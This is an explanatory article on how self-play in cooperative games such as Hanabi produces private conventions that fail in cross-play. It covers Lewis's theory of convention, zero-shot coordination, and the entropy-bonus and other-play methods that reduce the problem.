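# Private conventions in cooperative self-play, and the methods that remove them

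## Self-play, conventions and the test that exposes them

Self-play trains artificial agents by having one policy, or rule for choosing actions, control every player in a game and improve by playing with itself. In cooperative games, it often produces partners that do very well together but badly with anyone else, because during training they settled on signals and habits that an outsider could not guess. Researchers call these conventions. A convention is private when it depends on chance events in one training run, so that only agents from that run share it. Research on the subject draws on the philosophy of convention, game theory and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and much of the experimental work uses the card game Hanabi.

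The standard everyday example of a convention is the side of the road. Drivers in the United States keep right and drivers in Britain keep left. Either rule works, but a road on which some people keep left and some keep right is dangerous for all of them. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used this case among others to work out what a convention is, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account as arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis starts from what he calls a coordination problem: people's interests largely agree, the best choice for each depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would do. A convention is a regularity that solves such a problem when it keeps coming up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his fuller definition, under which a regularity R is a convention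 in a group when five things hold:

1. Every member follows R.
2. Every member expects the others to follow R.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Provided that no more than one person departs from R, each member prefers that everybody follow it.
5. There is a rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow together with R, and each member would prefer universal conformity to R′ if no more than one person departed from that.

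All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary. The second and fourth sustain it, since a driver who expects oncoming cars to keep right has good reason to keep right too, which gives other drivers grounds for the same expectation. Traffic police hardly matter. Lewis remarks that he would drive on the left if everyone else did, whether or not there was a highway patrol.

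People form these expectations from precedent. A driver has seen thousands of cars keep to the right and infers that the stranger coming the other way has seen much the same. The shared past can be short and the group small. Lewis counts two people who fall into a rhythm while rowing a boat as having a convention for a few minutes, though a third person who climbs in would not know it.

Lewis was writing about people, and a trained neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to an expectation about its partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats talk of a learned agent's conventions as a convenient abstraction. Tyler Burge's old criticism of Lewis makes it easier to extend the concept to such agents. Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists, as an isolated society might believe its own language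 to be the only possible one. In his view, a convention is arbitrary because it arose by accident, and the same people could, with similar effort, have learned an incompatible one that served the same purpose. That description fits a trained agent rather well. *ConventionPlay* (2026) leaves out mental states altogether. It models conventions as sets of policies, which may overlap because an adaptable policy can follow several conventions, and it judges two policies compatible if they earn a high reward together.

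### Shared reward, separate views

These games are fully cooperative and have hidden information. No player sees the full state of the game, which in a card game is the complete arrangement of the cards, including the order of the deck. Each player receives its own observation and chooses an action. The rules, sometimes with an element of chance, then determine the next state, and all players share one reward, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. This set-up is formally called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

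A policy takes everything a player has seen and done so far and returns a probability for each available action. A joint policy contains one policy per player. Its expected return, J, is the total reward the team collects on average, sometimes with less weight on later rewards.

Self-play training searches for the joint policy with the highest J. Each seat can have its own network, or all seats can share one, as in two of the three learning agents that Bard and colleagues tested. Each network starts with random weights and plays a very large number of games, while the learning algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. One complete pass is a training run. Its seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and so determines the initial weights, the deals and the experimental moves. The same program can produce a different policy with a different seed.

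Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two robots approach each other and must avoid a collision. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left. Early in a training run, the robots choose almost at random. If slightly more of the successful passes happen on the right by luck, learning makes both robots slightly more likely to swerve right. This makes right a better choice for each of them, and after enough repetitions both always go right. Neither can then change alone without crashing. A run with a different random seed can settle on left instead. When robots from separate runs are paired, each equally likely to have learned left or right, they crash half the time.

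This does not matter much in chess, Go or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In these games, a player can take its strategy from one equilibrium while the opponent uses another, and its result will be no worse. In cooperative games, by contrast, players who follow different solutions can get a worthless result, even when the solutions are equally good.

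Whether a robot passes safely can therefore depend on whether it meets a copy of itself or an agent from another training run. A copy runs the same trained weights. If a factory installs the right-swerving policy in ten thousand robots, any two of them will pass safely, even if they have never met. A robot from another run may have the same source code, the same amount of practice and the same perfect record in self-play, and still swerve the wrong way.

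### The rules of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players; the rules here are for two. The deck has 50 cards in five colours (red, green, blue, yellow and white). Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Both players hold five cards facing outwards, so that each sees the partner's hand and never their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives, and on each turn a player does one of three things:

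- **Hint.** The player spends a token and names one colour or one rank that occurs in the partner's hand, pointing out every card that matches. "Your first and third cards are red" also means that the other three are not.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card face up, draws a new one and recovers a token. This is possible only when the team has fewer than eight.
- **Play.** The player puts down a card, with or without knowing what it is. If it comes next in its colour, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the card is lost and so is one life. The player draws a replacement either way, and a completed stack returns one token if the team is short of eight.

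The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the players lose their third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

Papers differ on how to score a game when the team loses all its lives. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, the score is zero. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, let the team keep its points, as did much of the earlier research. A team that loses its third life with 14 cards on the table therefore scores 0 in one paper and 14 in another, so anyone comparing scores between papers has to check which rule each one uses. Bard and colleagues judged that the choice makes little difference in self-play, where players do not misread each other, but a considerable difference when unfamiliar agents play together.

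Players don't have enough hints to spell everything out. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. There are 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank to identify, so good players have to get more information from a hint than its literal content.

On the first turn of a game, one player points to a single card in the partner's hand and says that it is red. The partner sees no red cards in the other player's hand. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so from the literal content of the hint, the card is playable with probability 3/10. Many people would play it anyway, because they would assume that nobody would point out a lone red card now unless it was useful. Two agents could just as easily settle on a system in which a red hint means "discard your oldest card". The rules guarantee only that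 this card is red and the other four are not, which is the hint's grounded information. Anything else the partner can infer from the hint depends on the policy of the player who gave it.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

To find out how far agents depend on private conventions, researchers train the same program several times and then swap the partners. Testing agents from different runs together is called cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas. Let A and B be joint policies from two runs, with A₁ and A₂ the parts of A that play the first and second seat. Then

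SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

SP is the self-play score and XP the cross-play score. XP averages over both seatings because a pair may do better when one particular agent moves first.

With more than two runs the results go into a matrix. The numbers below are invented, on the scale of Hanabi scores:

| First seat | Second seat: run A | Second seat: run B | Second seat: run C |
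|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 24 | 6 | 15 |
| Run B | 4 | 23 | 2 |
| Run C | 17 | 4 | 22 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and its mean is (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23. The other six cells hold the scores of pairs of agents trained separately, and their mean is (6 + 15 + 4 + 2 + 17 + 4) / 6 = 8. The gap between self-play and cross-play is therefore 15 points. For individual pairs, XP(A, B) is 5, XP(A, C) is 16 and XP(B, C) is 3. Real Hanabi agents have shown wider gaps.

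A single odd run can distort the cross-play mean. Run B appears in four of the six off-diagonal cells, so it lowers most of the scores being averaged. Runs A and C score tolerably together, and without B the gap would fall to 7. Wolski and colleagues had this problem when three of the eight seeds for one version of their program were noticeably weaker than the rest. They recommend using enough seeds to catch the different clusters of behaviour, and estimating the error from pairings that use each seed only once. The gap is also meaningless without the scores themselves, since three agents that ignore every hint and score 3 points with every partner have a gap of zero.

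A low cross-play score also doesn't identify the convention responsible. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point this out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* and use a more direct measure for Hanabi. For every card played, they compute the exact chance of failure from the hints and the visible cards, then compare it with how often such plays fail. The lone red card above has a literal failure rate of 70%. If an agent's plays in that position hardly ever fail, it is getting information from somewhere else. They concede that this need not be an elaborate code, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would produce the same result. Misread signals may also not account for all of a cross-play loss, because an unfamiliar partner can steer the game into positions that never arose in training, where an agent may play badly.

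Agents trained by self-play do not always do worse with partners from other seeds. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated driving agents from different seeds shared the road about as successfully as agents from the same seed. The tests used five seeds and covered pairs of cities such as Boston and Singapore. Researchers therefore have to measure whether private conventions form for each game and each training method.

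### The zero-shot coordination problem

Hu and colleagues treated the failure of agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners as a design problem. Several AI designers work independently, but their agents will have to cooperate in games that nobody can specify in advance, as self-driving cars from competing firms have to deal with each other in new traffic situations every day. The designers cannot agree on strategies, but they can agree on a learning rule, a procedure that takes in a game and produces a policy. The zero-shot coordination problem is to find the learning rule they should agree on. It is called "zero-shot" because the agents get no practice together before they are tested.

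In Treutlein and colleagues' more exact description, each designer uses the agreed rule to train a full team, keeps one agent and discards the rest. The remaining agents then play one game together, with no record of each other's past behaviour. Hu and colleagues also rule out focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone for reasons outside the game, such as a famous landmark when two friends have lost each other in New York. In their version the designers share no names for the actions, so they cannot solve the robots' problem by choosing the direction that comes first alphabetically.

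This problem is narrower than ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must join teammates who may have any habits at all, usually by learning about them as it goes. Here the partner comes from the same learning rule and was also built to play with strangers. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes the corresponding tests: ordinary cross-play pairs independent runs of one algorithm, and inter-algorithm cross-play pairs agents from different algorithms.

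Training agents with different random seeds is an easy substitute for having independent designers each write their own code. Wolski and colleagues tested whether it is an adequate one. They wrote 22 versions of a program for other-play, a training method that shuffles interchangeable labels such as card colours, and trained each with eight seeds on Yokai, a proposed alternative to Hanabi. Half of the versions played too poorly in self-play to test further. Among the other 11, agents trained with different seeds of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. The result supports the usual practice of testing across seeds, but it covers one game and one method, and a single team wrote all the versions. Separate firms might misread a specification in ways that this team did not think to imitate.

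One possible solution is for the two robots to slow down instead of swerving left or right. Suppose that slowing down always prevents a crash but takes a few extra seconds. If a learning rule led every designer's robot to slow down, robots from different designers would never collide, but even copies of the same robot would lose those seconds. Ordinary self-play doesn't favour this policy, because robots trained in the same run can learn to coordinate their swerves, which is faster.

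## Hanabi agents that play well only with their own copies

Hanabi players can give ten hints, five for colours and five for ranks, and any hint can acquire a meaning beyond its literal content. Separate training runs therefore have far more room to develop different conventions than in the case of two robots meeting in a corridor, which have only one thing to agree on. To measure the effect, Bard and colleagues in 2019 took the ten best agents from 50 independent runs of a learning program called ACHA, added one agent from another program, and had each pair play 1,000 two-player games. The agents averaged 20 points or more with their own copies but scored much lower with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any partner but themselves.

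The ACHA agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to signal that the partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. Bard and colleagues also tried to pair ACHA agents with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The ACHA agents made moves that SmartBot's rules treated as impossible, and SmartBot crashed. After some simple repairs, the pairs could finish their games but scored zero.

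### Twelve agents trained the same way

A year later Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem clearly in an experiment with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. Agents in training must sometimes try random actions, and a random hint confuses a partner that is still learning how to use hints. To reduce this confusion, SAD lets each agent see both the action its partner took and the action its partner rated best, but only during training. This makes signals clearer and helps agents learn to use them.

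Hu and colleagues trained networks of four shapes. All had two LSTM layers, which keep a running memory of the game. The shapes differed in whether one or two ordinary layers came before the LSTM layers, and in whether a shortcut connection went around the LSTM layers. Each shape was trained with three random seeds, for twelve agents in all, and every agent then played with itself and each of the others. Counting who moved first, there were 144 pairings, and each played 10,000 games.

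The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own copies, but only 2.52 with each other. Leaving out the worst of the twelve agents raises the cross-play average only to 3.02, so no single bad agent accounts for the gap.

Hu and colleagues recorded 1,000 self-play games for selected agents and counted which action followed each hint. They put the counts in a grid with ten rows, one for each colour or rank a player can name, and ten columns, for discarding or playing each of the five cards. The grid for the SAD agent with the best cross-play score looked very different from the grid for its worst partner. For example, the first agent used the hint for the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card, while the other agent took the same hint as a signal to play the second card.

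Suppose these two agents play together, and the first sees a worthless card in the first position of its partner's hand and names colour five. The partner plays its second card, and the team loses a life if that card doesn't fit on any stack. If the second agent gives the hint instead, to get a good card played, the first agent discards a different card, perhaps one the team needed. Neither response follows from the hint's grounded information.

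The grids are coarse because they average over the whole game and record only the next action. If a colour hint meant one thing early in the game and another later, the grid would blend the two meanings. The grids still show that the low scores came with incompatible codes, and that weak play did not cause those scores.

### How a hint acquires a meaning

Such a code can develop from an accident, without anyone programming it. A much smaller game, with invented numbers, shows how. A sender sees a card that is playable half the time and gives one of two hints, A or B, which have no meaning under the rules. A receiver, who can't see the card, either plays or discards it. The team earns a point if the receiver plays a playable card or discards an unplayable one, and nothing otherwise.

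At the start of training, the sender's random weights happen to make it give hint A for 55% of the playable cards and 45% of the unplayable ones. The receiver ignores the hints and plays half the time, so the team is right half the time. However, 55% of the cards that come with hint A are playable and 55% of those that come with hint B are not, so the receiver would be right more often if it played after A and discarded after B. Over thousands of games, training makes it slightly more likely to do so.

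This changes what the sender's choices are worth. Say the receiver now plays after 60% of A hints and 40% of B hints. For a playable card, hint A earns the point with probability 0.6 and hint B with probability 0.4. For an unplayable card, B is better by the same margin. The sender's tilt earned nothing at first, but now it pays, so learning widens it. A wider tilt makes hint A better evidence of a playable card, which gives the receiver more reason to rely on it:

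| Stage | Sender gives A: playable / unplayable card | Receiver plays: after A / after B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% / 45% | 50% / 50% | 50% |
| Receiver adjusts | 55% / 45% | 60% / 40% | 51% |
| Sender adjusts | 70% / 30% | 60% / 40% | 54% |
| Receiver adjusts | 70% / 30% | 80% / 20% | 62% |
| Sender adjusts | 95% / 5% | 80% / 20% | 77% |
| End | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% |

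The size of each step is arbitrary, but the direction isn't. Let the sender give hint A with probability ½ + x for a playable card and ½ − x for an unplayable one, and let the receiver play with probability ½ + y after A and ½ − y after B. The team is then right with probability

(½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy

The team gains when the receiver raises y, as long as x is positive, and when the sender raises x, as long as y is positive. Each increase makes the next one more valuable, until x and y reach ½ and the team makes no mistakes.

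If the random weights had tilted the sender the other way, 45% against 55%, x would have started negative. The receiver would have learned to discard after A, both tilts would have grown to −½, and 2xy would again have reached ½. The reversed code works just as well, and it is the alternative regularity that the fifth clause of Lewis's definition requires. But if a sender from the first run is paired with a receiver from the second, x is ½ and y is −½, and every decision is wrong. If half of all runs go each way, randomly matched partners are right half the time, which is no better than if they had ignored the hints.

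Once a code has formed, one player can't improve on it alone. If the sender swaps A and B but the receiver doesn't change, the team's score falls from 100% to zero. Bard and colleagues describe a related difficulty in Hanabi, where a partner's response to a hint depends on all the other situations in which the player gives that hint. The usual way of exploring, which is to try one unusual action at a time, can therefore misjudge how well a different code would work.

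Hanabi also has many more codes to choose from. The ACHA agent, for example, used colours to point out playable cards. If such a code matches each of the five colours with a different one of the five positions in the hand, there are 120 possible versions, and two runs that each picked one at random would agree on the meaning of one colour on average. Real codes have to be more complicated, because a player can name only colours that the partner holds.

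### Thirty runs with two signals

In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) trained agents on a game very close to this example. In their three-player version of Tiny Hanabi, chance deals one of two hands with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. That player sends one of two signals, and the other two players each choose an action that should match the hand. All three players get 1 if both actions match the hand and 0 otherwise.

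MacQueen and Wright ran self-play 30 times from different random starting points, for 10,000 iterations each. They used counterfactual regret minimization, a learning method from poker research that tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts towards the better ones. Some runs settled on one meaning for the signals and some on the other, and players from incompatible runs failed when paired. MacQueen and Wright measure this failure as vulnerability, a strategy's score with its training partners minus its worst score with partners from the other runs. The highest vulnerability was about 1, the worst possible in this game. Both receivers have to be right, so a single receiver from an incompatible run is enough to make the team fail.

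MacQueen and Wright used a closely related method on three-player Leduc poker, a small poker game with eight cards. Separate runs again ended in different strategies. On a scale from 0 for identical patterns of play to 1 for no overlap, the two least similar strategies in each batch of 30 runs were about 0.22 apart. Mixing strategies from different runs did almost no harm. The upper limits they calculated for the loss averaged around 0.026 units of winnings, and the measured losses were about 40% of those limits. Runs can evidently differ without being incompatible. A poker player doesn't need the others to read a signal correctly, and the strategies in this experiment stayed in a part of the game that is close to a set of two-player contests in which one side wins what the other loses.

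### What helps agents from different runs

Hu and colleagues trained a second set of twelve SAD agents with the auxiliary task of predicting whether cards were playable, discardable or still unknown. The self-play score hardly changed, at 24.09, but the cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 17.65. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task, which they say encourages all agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. This is plausible, since the correct answers come from the actual cards and are the same in every run. But the task doesn't rule out private codes, because an agent can also use its partner's code to improve its predictions.

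Without the worst of the twelve agents, the average rises from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent scored only about half a point with the other eleven. Yet the self-play scores were so close together that it must have done about as well as the rest with its own copies. Eleven runs had found fairly compatible ways to play and one had not. A developer who trained a single agent could not have told from its self-play score which kind it was.

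For a trial with human players, Hu and colleagues also used a self-play agent that the inventors of SAD had already published. It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but far lower with people. The 20.99 is not directly comparable with the 2.52 for the twelve agents, because this agent's partners all came from runs with the same settings, whereas the twelve had four different network shapes. Hu and colleagues also chose this agent from the published ones for its cross-play score.

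A good cross-play score can also mean that agents avoid the hints they would misread. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two groups of four agents, with the members of each group playing each other throughout. Agents from different groups averaged about 20 points together, compared with about 23.5 within a group. Their response grids showed that the two groups used colour hints in very different ways, but the cross-group score stayed fairly high because the agents seldom gave colour hints.

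Separate runs of Rainbow, another learning program that Bard and colleagues tested, ended in nearly the same strategy. The agents hinted at colours three to four times less often than the ACHA agents and mostly named ranks, typically to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues offer two guesses as to why the runs were so similar. Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, which leaves few codes to choose from. They also acted so randomly early in training that every game ended in failure, so all runs may have started learning from the same point. Their signal for the newest card is still a convention, but it comes from the program instead of the random seed. The best Rainbow agent averaged 20.64 in two-player self-play, lower than the best ACHA agent's 22.73.

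Other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the plain SAD agents' cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Many learning programs give agents a small entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over several actions instead of settling on one. Making this bonus larger is simpler than other-play and may work as well or better. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large enough bonus leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. The proof covers an idealised kind of learning, with infinitely small steps and a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation.

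In the game with hints A and B, an entropy bonus can prevent a private code, but it can also prevent any code from forming. When both tilts are small, the reward pushes the sender's tilt x up with a force of 2y, and a bonus of weight α pulls it back with a force of 4αx. For the receiver's tilt y, the forces are 2x and 4αy. If α is above ½, the pull is stronger, so the accidental 55% shrinks back to 50% and the team stays at 50% correct.

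Hanabi agents can accomplish a lot with the literal content of hints. Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a memory layer and an entropy bonus, weighted at 0.05, that rewards randomness in the agents' choices. They report nearly perfect cross-play between seeds, better than all earlier methods designed for the purpose. After training, they had the agents always take their most probable action, which often recovers points lost to the extra randomness. The SAD agents' cross-play score of 2.52 therefore reflects one way of training, and self-play in Hanabi need not lead to such poor cross-play. In Yokai, however, an entropy bonus large enough to make all seeds converge on the same policy left the agents playing extremely badly.

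Results from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, are mixed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that high entropy clearly improved cross-play in Hanabi with three and four colours, but that agents from different seeds still scored very low together in two Overcooked kitchens that allow several solutions. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked can keep improving up to an entropy weight of 0.50, while the earlier Overcooked studies they know of stopped at 0.1. The findings may differ partly because "high" entropy has a different meaning in each paper.

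### Driving agents without private conventions

The simulated drivers in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* also learned by self-play but showed no sign of private conventions. The researchers tested 48 saved stages of training across three transfers between cities, pairing five seeds in every combination at each stage. They measured the share of cars that reached their goals in nine-second scenes. Average success in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point. The most successful stage in the transfer from Boston to Singapore reached 94.3% in both.

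They attribute this to the starting point of training, a policy that had learned to imitate human drivers in the first city. Training penalised agents for moving away from that policy, so agents trained with different seeds had little opportunity to develop different habits.

The task probably helped as well. The map gave the agents the direction of traffic, so they did not have to settle which side of the road to use. In one example, a policy trained to imitate Singapore's drivers, who keep left, kept driving on the left in Boston and caused a head-on collision. After self-play on the Boston map, all the cars in the same scene kept right. Each car also earned its own reward, 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road, so it gained nothing by passing on information unless that made its own trip easier. The roads were also rather empty. The typical Singapore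 test scene had three vehicles, and in the typical training scene the average distance to the nearest other vehicle was 124 metres. With so few close encounters, incompatible habits might have had little effect on the success rate.

The researchers ran these cross-play tests only on agents that had started from human driving, so the results can't separate the effects of the starting policy and the task. In another test, one trained car drove among cars that replayed recorded human journeys, and it succeeded less often. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to rely on other cars to yield or let them merge, which would be a convention shared by all the seeds. But replayed cars can't react, so some of the drop would occur even without a convention.

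Hanabi has two features that make private conventions likely. Several codes work equally well and the rules don't favor any of them, and players need to use their actions as signals because literal hints can't convey everything. Private conventions can also form without signalling, as with the swerving robots and the Overcooked kitchens, where agents can settle on incompatible ways of moving around each other. But signalling makes the problem much worse, because each new signal multiplies the number of possible codes.

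Colour hints leave more room for private conventions than rank hints do. The rules give ranks different roles, since a 1 can start a stack and a 5 cannot, but swapping red and blue leaves the game unchanged. Fukushima and Puphal measured how much the two kinds of hint convey beyond their literal content. They used agents from the last stage of off-belief learning, a training method that starts without conventions and adds them by degrees. When these agents played a card right after a colour hint pointed to it, they failed 40.3 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information alone. After a rank hint, the difference was 11.9 points. In games between people of all skill levels on an online Hanabi site, the differences were 40.9 points for colour and 20.1 for rank. Part of the gap is built into the measure, because a rank hint often tells the player more about whether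 a card is playable, so a convention can add less to it than to a colour hint.

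## Ten levers and shuffled colours: other-play

Hu and colleagues introduce other-play with a game much simpler than Hanabi. Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers, without talking to each other. If they pull the same lever, the team gets 1 point, and otherwise it gets nothing. The levers have no names or numbers, so the players can only choose at random. They match one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.1.

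Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 points and the other nine still pay 1. Two players who each choose at random among those nine match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time. That lever pays the least, but it is the only one a player can single out from the description of the game, and the player can expect a stranger to do the same.

Self-play training leads away from this solution because it searches for the pair of policies with the highest score. Two agents that practise together can score 1 by settling on any of the nine better levers, whereas the odd lever would give them only 0.9. A run could end on the odd lever only by getting stuck there, if the random starting weights made both agents pull it at least 11% more often than any other. In a test with 30 seeds, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners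 and failed with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

Deeper reasoning about the partner doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent assumes that its partner pulls levers at random. Each of the nine better levers is then worth 0.1 on average and the odd one 0.09, so the agent picks one of the nine. A second agent, trained to respond to the first, copies its choice, and each later agent copies the one before it. Hu and colleagues tried this approach, known as k-level reasoning, in Hanabi. Over ten levels, the cross-play score never rose above 6.87.

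The odd lever is also the wrong choice in ad hoc teamwork, where the partner may follow any convention. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent that has to join a random self-play agent should pull one of the nine better levers, because its partner will pull one of those. The odd lever is the right choice only if the partner's designer was solving the same problem.

### Symmetries

The nine better levers are interchangeable, and other-play needs an exact definition of what that means. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves the game as it was. For all states s and s′, joint actions a, and observations o of player i, it must satisfy

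P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i)

Here P is the probability that the game moves from s to s′ after the players take the actions a, R is the reward for that step, and O is the probability that player i observes o. Forkel and colleagues also require that φ leave the probabilities of the starting states unchanged and map legal actions to legal actions.

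Swapping two of the better levers passes this test if the swap applies to both players' actions. Swapping one of them with the odd lever fails, because it changes a reward from 1 to 0.9. The nine better levers can be rearranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, and every arrangement is a symmetry. Hu and colleagues' other example is a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. Mirroring the room from top to bottom and swapping the commands "up" and "down" leaves the robot's task unchanged.

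In Hanabi, the relevant symmetries are the 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the five colours (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022, *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*).

A symmetry can relabel a policy too. If τ is everything a player has seen and done so far, the relabelled policy φ(π) is the one for which

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

A policy might play its newest card after a red hint and discard its oldest card after a blue hint. Swapping red and blue reverses these responses. If both players make this swap, the team scores exactly as well as before, but if only one does, they misread each other's hints.

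Muglich and colleagues call a policy equivariant if it stays the same under every relabelling. "Always pull the odd lever" is one example. Another, in Hanabi, is "play the newest card that a colour hint points to", since it treats all five colours alike. An equivariant policy can still respond to colours, but if two colours were swapped, their roles in the policy would swap too.

### The other-play objective

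Self-play training looks for the joint policy π = (π₁, π₂) with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-play changes the quantity that training maximises:

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

E_φ is the average over all symmetries of the game, each equally likely. So an agent practises with a partner that follows the same strategy but may use different names for things that the rules treat alike.

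If both agents always pull the same one of the nine better levers, their self-play score is 1. Under other-play, random relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so J_OP is 1/9. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, so the agents still score 0.9 when both pull it, and training now favours it.

The same reasoning applies to the two robots that have to pass each other. A small game from Forkel and colleagues has suitable payoffs, if one reads its three actions as swerving right, swerving left and slowing down:

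| | Partner swerves right | Partner swerves left | Partner slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swerve right** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Swerve left** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Slow down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only symmetry, apart from leaving everything as it is, swaps left and right. Two robots that both swerve right score 2 in self-play, but under other-play the partner swerves left half the time, so they average 0. Slowing down scores 1 either way. Other-play therefore produces robots that slow down. Each team scores one point less with its own copies but avoids crashing into partners it did not train with.

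Other-play also stops the private code in the game with hints A and B before it can start. There, the team was right with probability ½ + 2xy, where x was the sender's tilt towards using A for playable cards and y the receiver's tilt towards playing after A. The hints have no meaning under the rules, so swapping them is a symmetry. With the partner relabelled half the time, the team is right with probability

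½(½ + 2xy) + ½(½ − 2xy) = ½

This holds for any x and y. Neither player gains by increasing its tilt, so nothing pushes an accidental 55% higher. But this game has no safe alternative like the odd lever, and other-play leaves the team guessing.

### Why a relabelled partner can stand in for a stranger

The definition of J_OP(π) relabels only one player's half of π, but Hu and colleagues prove that the average score is the same when both players relabel independently. Each player draws a random symmetry before the game starts, relabels its half of π accordingly, and keeps those labels until the game ends.

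The proof relies on two facts. First, relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their score, because they are then playing the same game under new names. Second, applying the same further symmetry after every symmetry of a game gives the full set of symmetries again, each appearing once. For example, a square has four rotations, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and adding 90 degrees to each gives the same four in a different order.

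Start from the definition, with φ₂ as the partner's relabelling:

J_OP(π) = E_φ₂ [ J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) ]

Applying a further symmetry φ₁ to both players leaves every score in this average unchanged. That is true of any φ₁, so one can also average over all of them:

J_OP(π) = E_φ₁,φ₂ [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))) ]

The partner's policy now carries two relabellings. For any particular φ₁, however, "φ₂ followed by φ₁" runs through the whole set of symmetries as φ₂ does, so it is just another random relabelling, independent of φ₁. It can therefore be written as a single φ₂:

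J_OP(π) = E_φ₁,φ₂ [ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ]

This is the score two players get when each relabels independently. With the levers, each player would pick one of the nine better levers at random, so they would match one time in nine, the same 1/9 as above.

J_OP therefore predicts how well an agent will do with a stranger who learned the same strategy under different names, but not with one who learned a different strategy.

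### The best rule when nobody shares labels

Hu and colleagues argue from this result that other-play is the best learning rule that independent designers could agree on. They call a pair of learning rules a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can raise the expected score by changing only their own rule. They claim that it is a meta-equilibrium for both designers to use other-play, and that no other meta-equilibrium has a higher score.

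The argument assumes that the designers share no labels for states and actions. If nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, a learning rule must be equally likely to produce a policy of pulling any one of them. More generally, a rule must output a policy and each of its relabelled versions with the same probability. Each designer is then in effect mixing evenly over relabelled policies, and other-play finds the mixture with the highest return.

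If the levers were numbered and both designers had the same numbering, they could agree to have their agents pull the lowest-numbered lever that pays 1. The agents would then do better, scoring 1 every time.

Treutlein and colleagues turned the informal assumption into a definition. Each designer trains on a separate copy of the game, with the states, actions and observations renumbered at random. The policies are then translated back into the original game and tested together. A rule about the lowest-numbered lever fails because lever 1 is a different lever in each designer's copy. Treutlein and colleagues also found that Hu and colleagues' proof relies on the unstated assumption that the other-play objective has a single best solution, but some games have several that don't work together.

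Real designers often share labels. Engineers at two car companies both know which side is left, and a rule that makes them ignore this will sometimes lose them points. Other-play is designed for cases where designers lack such knowledge or can't be sure the other side will use it in the same way.

### Shuffling the colours in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues applied the relabelling during training. At the start of each game, the program independently draws one of the 120 colour permutations for each agent. The agent then sees and acts through its own permutation until the game ends.

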